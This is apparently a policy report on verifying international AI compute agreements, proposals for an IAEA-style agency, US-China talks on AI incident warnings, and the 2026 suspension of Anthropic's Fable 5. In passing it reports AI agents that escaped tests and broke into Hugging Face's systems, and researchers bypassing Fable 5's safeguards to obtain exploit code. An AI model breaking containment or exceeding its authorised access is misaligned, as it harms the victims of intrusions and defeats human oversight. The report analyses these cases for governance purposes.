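Inspectors on site can count a random sample of chips, match their serial numbers to the register and install cameras to check that the chips aren't moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors may also see things unrelated to the agreement. To limit this, Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing.

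Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. The bluntest way for their owner to prove restraint is to unplug them and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes this as a last resort because the owner loses all the benefit of running existing models.

A less intrusive method is to monitor the chips' power use. An inspector reads the code once, while a meter records how much power the chips draw when they do approved work. After that, the inspector watches only the meter and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes. The readings are imprecise, and a government may not allow even one look at the code.

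Inspectors could instead check how the chips are connected. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, while a few dozen can answer customers' questions. Network equipment could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed an agreement soon, although new training techniques could make it obsolete.

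### Testing a model in a locked room

Other methods get closer to the model itself. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so that a secure computer can compare it with the work the owner declared. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, which does not require a processor that both sides trust. Somebody would still have to work out from the recordings whether the activity was allowed.

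Chips could also sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a result. This would be the most direct evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws once a chip is built, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

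One of these features, Confidential Computing, is meant to let two parties run a test without showing each other their secrets. They agree on a program, then the developer supplies its model and the tester supplies its questions, both encrypted so that only that program on that hardware can read them. The chip runs the test and signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that works on privacy technology. The parties in that pilot were on good terms, and the same hardware might not withstand a hostile state.

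Rivals could avoid relying on the developer's chips by building a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both of them guard. The verifying side would supply and operate the computers. The inspected side would control the outer room, block radio signals and check what people carried out. It could then load its model onto the cluster, which would release little more than a verdict.

A verifier could also use a trusted cluster to check how a developer trained its model. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier would then repeat randomly chosen segments and check whether the results matched. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has misreported 50 of them. Repeating 60 at random would give about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50. This would take 6% of the computing power used in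 the original run, so even a "small" trusted cluster might need thousands of chips to check the largest models.

A developer might show inspectors a weaker version of a secret model, and cryptography can help them detect this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the fingerprint. If the model in the test and the model in use have the same hash, they are the same model, and the hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. However, the chips that calculate the hash have to be trustworthy, both in the test and wherever the model runs.

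None of this improves the test itself. Evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and both sides could then reliably verify a result that understates its capabilities.

### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. They rely on how hard it is for hundreds of people to keep the same secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and neither figure is likely to include everyone who would notice a violation. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person and ask only questions from an agreed list, which would limit what the inspectors learned about the technology.

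Nobody knows how reliable this would be against a state that chose a small, loyal team. It may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. National intelligence services can also provide human evidence without the other side's consent, but a third country can't easily check their claims.

The times in the table are mostly Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long a method would take to become usable if somebody did the work.

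| Method | What it shows | What it reveals to the other side | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Which chips and data centres a state admits to having | Their location and number | Under a year |
| Satellites | Large buildings and power supplies | What is visible from above | Under a year |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Whatever is in view | Usable now |
| Power readings | Whether chips are still doing approved work | Power use, and the code at least once | Under two years |
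| Limits on connections | That chips can't easily join a large training run | Network layout | Under a year |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Ideally only a verdict | Unfinished designs |
| Certificates from chips | Which code and data produced a result | Ideally only a verdict | Existing chips probably too insecure |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the declared run took place | Ideally only a verdict | One to five years |
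| Hashes | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Almost nothing | One to four years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | What they choose to say, or let slip | Usable now, reliability unknown |

The verification methods that reveal the least tend to be the least ready for use. Scher and Thiergart observe that more access can often make up for missing technology, so governments in a hurry would have to accept more intrusive inspections than governments that had prepared.

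### What 100,000 chips can do in 90 days

Most proposals rely on limiting the size of training runs, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is

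100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows roughly how large a model the owner could have trained in that time. Even if the 40% figure is wrong, the total was at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what the chips would do at full speed. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and this data centre could pass that level in about a month.

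The calculation gives an upper limit on how much computing the owner could have done. It doesn't show that the owner trained a model, since the chips might have spent the 90 days serving customers. If there was a model, its abilities would depend on its data, its designers' skill and what they did after the main training run. They would also depend on how much computing power users give it for each problem, because recent models do better with more. The calculation also doesn't show whether the model is safe, since the same 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations could produce one with careful safeguards or none.

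The limit also becomes less effective over time because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing power. According to Barnett, estimates of this improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year. The table applies both rates to the example.

| Years later | Operations needed, at 3 times a year | Chips needed for 90 days | Operations needed, at 60 times a year | Chips needed for 90 days |
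|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 8.6 × 10²² | 28 |

At the lower rate, a developer could match the original model after a little over a year without crossing a limit of 10²⁶. At the higher rate, it would take about three months. It seems unlikely that anyone could keep up the higher rate for two years, but even at the lower rate, a treaty with a fixed limit would soon be out of date.

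Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller data centres. Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power probably can't hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest models closely while everyone else prepares defences, for example by fixing software before many people have a model that can attack it.

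Limits on training also do nothing about a model that already exists. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He also doubts that a state could prove it had deleted a model, since the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte.

### An atomic energy agency for AI?

An institution would have to run the verification. The Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, suggests one that would set standards, enable verification and convene states. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN secretary-general welcomed the idea, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not say which capability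 thresholds would lead the institution to act.

Convening governments, setting standards and verifying compliance require very different amounts of access. An agency could convene governments as soon as someone reported that a model had crossed a threshold, and it would need no inspectors to do so. Setting standards requires expertise, some of which the testing institutes already have. Verification requires the right to enter data centres, or at least to receive evidence from them. It would make sense to begin with convening, which could be useful within months if developers had a duty to report.

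The comparison with the IAEA works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are scarce and expensive, and inspectors can count them. The nuclear system also gives countries a reason to join by offering help with civilian technology in return for inspections. Belfield proposes a similar bargain, with an agency to share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that follow its rules. This would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, whose companies design many of the chips.

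The comparison also fails because AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied, and because the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Enforcement would be a problem too. The IAEA looks for violations but leaves the response to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so if an AI agency designed like the IAEA reported a violation by either country, that country could block the Council from responding.

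Belfield expected an agency to develop from the summits and the network of testing institutes, with joint evaluations leading to trial inspections of data centres. The institutes have carried out joint evaluations, but China is not a member of the network, so the cooperation so far is among countries that are not each other's main concern.

Some support has come from the companies. In June 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called for an international organisation that would let the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* attributes the same demand to Anthropic, but the article's only quote from Anthropic is that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. A company risks little by asking for an agency that may take a decade to arrive. It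 could show it was serious by offering one of its data centres for a trial of these methods. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes among the most useful next steps.

### A treaty that somebody has already drafted

The most detailed proposal, and one of the most drastic, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI. It contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could lead to human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

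The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until better hardware allowed less intrusive checks. People could keep using existing models.

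The data centre in the example would reach the upper limit in under seven hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal. A limit this low also requires very accurate verification. If inspectors could account for 95% of the example's computing power, the missing 5% would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which hardly matters under a limit of 10²⁶ but is sixteen times the limit in the draft.

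The draft also restricts some AI research, because better methods would keep making small training runs more powerful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Research is harder to monitor than computing power, so this is probably the weakest part of the plan.

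Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages. The early stages could be useful even to governments that don't share their view of extinction risk. For instance, a register of chips would support a much milder agreement under which developers test every large model before they use it.

### Intrusion, espionage, delay and power

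Many governments would object to inspectors in their data centres, especially military ones. The usual reply is to inspect only very large clusters and to use methods that don't touch the code. Barnett thinks military sites could remain a problem even if they contain nothing forbidden, because a rival would still need proof of that. Technical studies tend to leave such objections out, so a method that engineers call feasible may still be unacceptable to every defence ministry. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, compares ways to verify and enforce limits on computing power but explicitly sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

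Espionage is a more specific worry, since a monitoring device might contain something its makers haven't disclosed. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, take apart a random sample of devices, and limit how much information leaves the building. The limit protects a model's weights very well. If a trusted cluster released a thousand characters a day, a terabyte of weights would take more than two million years to get out. But the idea behind a new training method might fit on one page, so the inspected side would also have to read what was leaving.

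Inspections could also produce false accusations. For instance, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an honest operator's records may not match what the chips did. Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response that starts with a request for clarification and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, moves to a closer inspection, a temporary pause or a partial penalty.

The objection about delay is harder to answer. Belfield thought institutions of this kind might take years or decades to build, and a lead in AI capability may last only months. Governments could start with declarations, inspections and interviews, which need little new technology, but these are also among the more intrusive methods. Barnett argues that chips will spread to more places and that dangerous models can't be recalled once released, so some options may disappear while governments decide whether they need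 them.

The last objection is that an agency able to stop dangerous AI would itself be dangerous. Some proposals involve chips that refuse to run work without a valid licence, and whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting the verifier see every licence without being able to refuse one. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the present course creates more. Their governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when few governments have to consent. Every other country would have to accept inspections under rules that those two could rewrite.

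## What can the United States and China agree on?

By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and their presidents had reportedly agreed that people should stay in charge of military decisions. None of this requires either country to show the other a model, a data centre or a test result, and the two governments are a long way from admitting each other's inspectors.

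### Why each side distrusts the talks

American developers guard their weights and their unreleased models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many models but say little about the chips and data behind them, and Beijing keeps its armed forces' use of AI secret. Both governments also want to hide how far ahead or behind they are, which even a friendly warning could reveal. If an American official warned Beijing that a new kind of model could take over a hospital's network unaided, Beijing would also learn that such a model exists.

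Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators suspected the United States wanted talks because it was losing ground. By then, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, instead thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

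Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, similarly said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also quotes his plan to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans see the talks partly as a way to export their own rules.

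The main American suspicion is that Chinese developers have stolen intellectual property. On 21 July, the day Reuters reported that AI talks were planned for September, Bessent said the US government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that he raised the possibility of sanctions. One form of the alleged theft is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this.

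Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the closeness of the race as another obstacle. VOA reports that he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side would therefore gain a lot by being the only one to break an agreement that slowed it down, so they have looked for rules that slow neither of them down.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

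Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the first such rule, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to make the same commitment.

Biden and Xi could agree partly because the rule required no disclosure. Neither government had to describe its command system, explain where it uses AI to detect missiles or choose targets, or let anyone check. Neither leader had much reason to hand the decision to a machine, so there was little temptation to cheat.

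The understanding does not specify how much a human must do. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only evidence of an attack is a software warning, is formally in control but depends heavily on the software. A stronger rule would also cover the warning systems, but checking compliance would require information that neither military is likely to share.

In November 2026, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had extended the principle to other military decisions when they met in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. These rules are very different, because an air-defence system that shoots down missiles by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second.

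According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention the military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The 2024 understanding at least specified one such decision, and both sides put it in writing.

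### One dialogue with two names

Biden's officials held a single round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of that meeting in one sentence.

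Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The White House said the channel was meant to help de-escalate serious incidents. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the American announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what information each side would share.

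The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry instead called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Asked about Trump's term, the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The difference is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but it could become a practical problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligent in the usual sense. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could say that the system involved was too ordinary to count. The negotiators could prevent this by defining incidents by what happened, regardless of how intelligent the system was.

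The two governments also differ on the role other countries should have in governing AI. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. He seems willing to accept rules agreed with China, which he regards as the only other serious competitor, but not rules that other countries help to write.

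### Did the November talks take place?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, earlier in November, Bessent said he wanted the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. He also said the two countries were setting up a direct way for either to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list these subjects, and as of 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange.

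Two days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific countries. They discussed AI along with trade, Taiwan and Iran. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

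The presidents talked about AI in November, but the public record up to November 24 does not establish that officials held a working session of the dialogue. By then, neither government had published a threshold for warnings or named the people who would send and receive them. Officials may have settled some of this in private. If so, they need to tell the developers who would have to supply the warnings.

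Three days before the meeting, the American commerce department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules. The leaders discussed AI safety anyway, which suggests they can keep the two subjects somewhat separate.

### How a warning would travel

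If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, a warning would have to pass through five steps before it could help.

| Step | In the United States | In China | How secrecy could stop the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | The developer or the victim | The developer or the victim | The developer doesn't look closely, or the victim hides the breach |
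| The company tells its government | State laws only: 15 days in California, or 24 hours if life is in danger; 72 hours in New York from January 2027 | Network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours | The company decides that the law doesn't cover the event |
| Officials decide whether to tell the other country | No public threshold | No public threshold | They classify the finding, or fear revealing a weakness or a lead |
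| The message goes abroad | No publicly named office | No publicly named office | The sender removes details that the recipient needs |
| The recipient responds | No public procedure | No public procedure | The recipient can't check the story and suspects an attack |

The second step, unlike the first, depends on law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only part of such a system. California's officials may pass the reports they receive to the federal government, but they don't have to. An executive order in May 2026 asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models before release, according to a news article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026), but sharing a model for testing is different from reporting an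 incident.

China's deadlines, in force since November 2025, are much shorter, and operators of critical infrastructure have only an hour to report an incident. But the rules concern harm to networks and data. They would probably catch an attack on a Chinese port, because the port would have to report it, but would be less likely to catch a Chinese developer's agent misbehaving in the laboratory or breaking into a computer in another country. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't help much either, because they exempt systems that a company has not offered to the Chinese public.

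The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents on 20 July, shows how much the deadlines matter. If Hugging Face had been Chinese and the attack had been reportable in California, OpenAI could have lawfully waited until 4 August, 24 days after the attack began, to tell even Californian officials. New York's 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline up to 23 July.

At the third step, the experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds. Triolo would expect a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's threshold is better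 for early warning. It is also easier to apply because officials don't have to estimate the damage during an incident, but minor intrusions could overwhelm the channel.

The fourth step poses the hardest secrecy problem. A useful warning might have to identify which software flaw the agent used. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies that make network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, and American officials and researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence uses some of these reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. A warning sent before the software's maker has fixed the flaw could therefore help a rival exploit it. The sender could instead name the affected machines and explain how to isolate them.

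The recipient must then interpret the message. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks a message about an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

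A warning that depends on five steps would often fail even if each step were fairly reliable. If each had an 80% chance of working, the warning would get through and receive a sensible response only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95% per step, it would succeed 77% of the time. Letting a developer contact the victim directly while also informing both governments would remove some of the steps.

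### What Chinese companies and officials have promised

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but were late with their safety frameworks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open. The text resembles the Western commitments in many respects, but it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable.

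The most detailed Chinese framework came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, they proposed "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested models from several countries and reported that none had crossed a red line. The red and yellow lines are similar to what American developers call capability thresholds, so the two countries' engineers have some common vocabulary for discussing when a warning would be due.

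China's national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025, which treats loss of human control as a serious risk. The framework is advisory, but Chinese law requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. That assessment deals largely with what a chatbot says, including about politics. A Chinese company may therefore face stricter official checks than an American one before it releases a product, yet tell the public less about whether the product can help someone build a weapon.

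In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would help countries, especially poorer ones, share AI technology and coordinate their rules. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan to export American AI to allies and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese proposal could help spread common standards, but it did not offer foreigners a way to inspect unreleased Chinese models. Washington is unlikely to join a body that it regards as serving Chinese interests, so the bilateral dialogue will probably remain the main way for the two governments to warn each other.

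### When anyone can download the model

American officials can test an open-weight Chinese model without China's permission. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. It found that agents built on one of them were on average twelve times as likely as the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI has an interest in results that favour American products, but anyone who doubts the result for DeepSeek can download the model and run the test. Chinese officials can't download the weights of Claude or GPT-6 to test them in the same way.

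Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can't see the training data, the developer's own test results or any stronger model it has kept back. Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but only sells access to some of the largest. If more Chinese companies withheld weights this way, American officials would lose their easiest source of information.

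Open release also makes a channel for reporting incidents less balanced. Anthropic usually has a record when someone misuses Claude, but DeepSeek may never find out when someone downloads its model and misuses it on a private computer. If each government promised to report incidents involving its companies' models, the United States would have to report more, because its companies would know about more incidents.

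The United States and China could agree on notice before major AI releases. A Chinese developer about to publish the weights of a very capable model could tell both governments a week or two in advance. This would reveal little secret information, since the weights would soon be public anyway, and it would give hospitals and banks some time to prepare. The developer would lose some of the surprise of its release, and American companies would have to accept a similar duty for the major models they sell.

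### Small agreements, and the case against them

Several experts VOA consulted favour starting small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes badly wrong.

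The United States and China have a good precedent in the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to stop dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. Officers from the two navies met to review the agreement almost every year afterwards, and neither navy had to reveal what its ships could do. But an American captain could see when a Soviet destroyer came too close, while the conduct of an AI company is mostly invisible from abroad.

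China's record with the United States is less encouraging. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks on safety at sea because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The following February, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases China withdrew from contact during a crisis, which is when an incident channel would be needed. Triolo thinks such a channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information in it. A technical office that exchanged routine weekly messages might last longer than a telephone line between ministers, because refusing to answer its messages would make less of a political statement.

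An agreement can also give false comfort. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain, and set up a hotline and regular talks. The next year the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun well before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Politicians who could point to the agreement may have felt less need to improve cyber defences. "Joint guardrails" whose contents are not published carry the same risk.

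Whether talks help a rival depends on what the two sides exchange. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. A list of ways agents have escaped from tests would help developers in both countries build better containment but do little to make their models more capable. Describing how a company gets better results from its chips would help a competitor and isn't necessary for any safety agreement.

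Break-ins by AI agents are a good subject for a first rule between the United States and China. Each government would promise to tell the other promptly when one of its companies' agents had broken into a system in the other's territory. The victim might discover the intrusion anyway, so a company or government that stayed silent would risk exposure. A state could pass off deliberate spying as the work of a runaway agent, so the rule would need a safeguard. It could require a government that claimed an accident to hand over the agent's record of what it did on the victim's machines. The government could forge that record, but the victim could compare it with its own logs.

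## What influence do countries without leading AI companies have?

Every country except the United States and China relies on foreign companies for the most capable AI models. Between April and July 2026, several American allies gained access to Anthropic's newest models, lost it overnight and partly regained it, and they had no say in any of these changes. Such countries can influence developers through their markets, testing skills, supplies and diplomacy, but most of these work better for getting access to a model than for changing what its developer does.

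### Nineteen days without Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. Foreign institutions soon wanted to join. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported the first plans for British access. At the end of the month, the White House opposed extending access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Journal gave a shortage of computing power as a reason. Anthropic denied this in a statement to Axios, reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

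After several more weeks of talks with the US government, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme once they met the company's security requirements. It didn't name the countries, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

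On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

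Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same code. The company has an obvious interest in that result. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the government did not publish its letter, and that one unconfirmed report gave a different motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Foreign governments therefore couldn't tell what Anthropic would have to fix before they got the models back.

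On 26 June, the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the department's letter, which called these organisations "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, which ENISA began testing only in September.

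The German broadcaster DW reported that the US government's conditions for lifting the ban included finding and dealing with security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised American officials early access to its most powerful future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks (ways around those safeguards), and staff and computing power to help with testing. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but within three weeks of blocking a product, the company's home government had secured more specific promises than the developers made in Paris five months later.

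### What the allies learned

Graylin and Rosenwasser, two American policy analysts, point out that the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI, but never to a model. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how customers lost a working service without notice and usually without any claim for compensation. Buying it through a different cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to Anthropic and all the platforms lost the models together. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

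Helping to make a model safer didn't protect a country's access either. Britain's AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for it.

American customers also lost the models, which may have helped to shorten the ban. If developers learn to verify customers' nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and officials in Washington would hear fewer complaints. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the US government, no longer the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. An American developer can therefore keep a promise of access only if Washington allows it.

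Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, though the ban might have been an aberration, since it ended quickly. Their view looks stronger since September, when the White House reportedly asked companies to delay AISI's access to new models.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has about 450 million people, and few large companies want to give up selling to them. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

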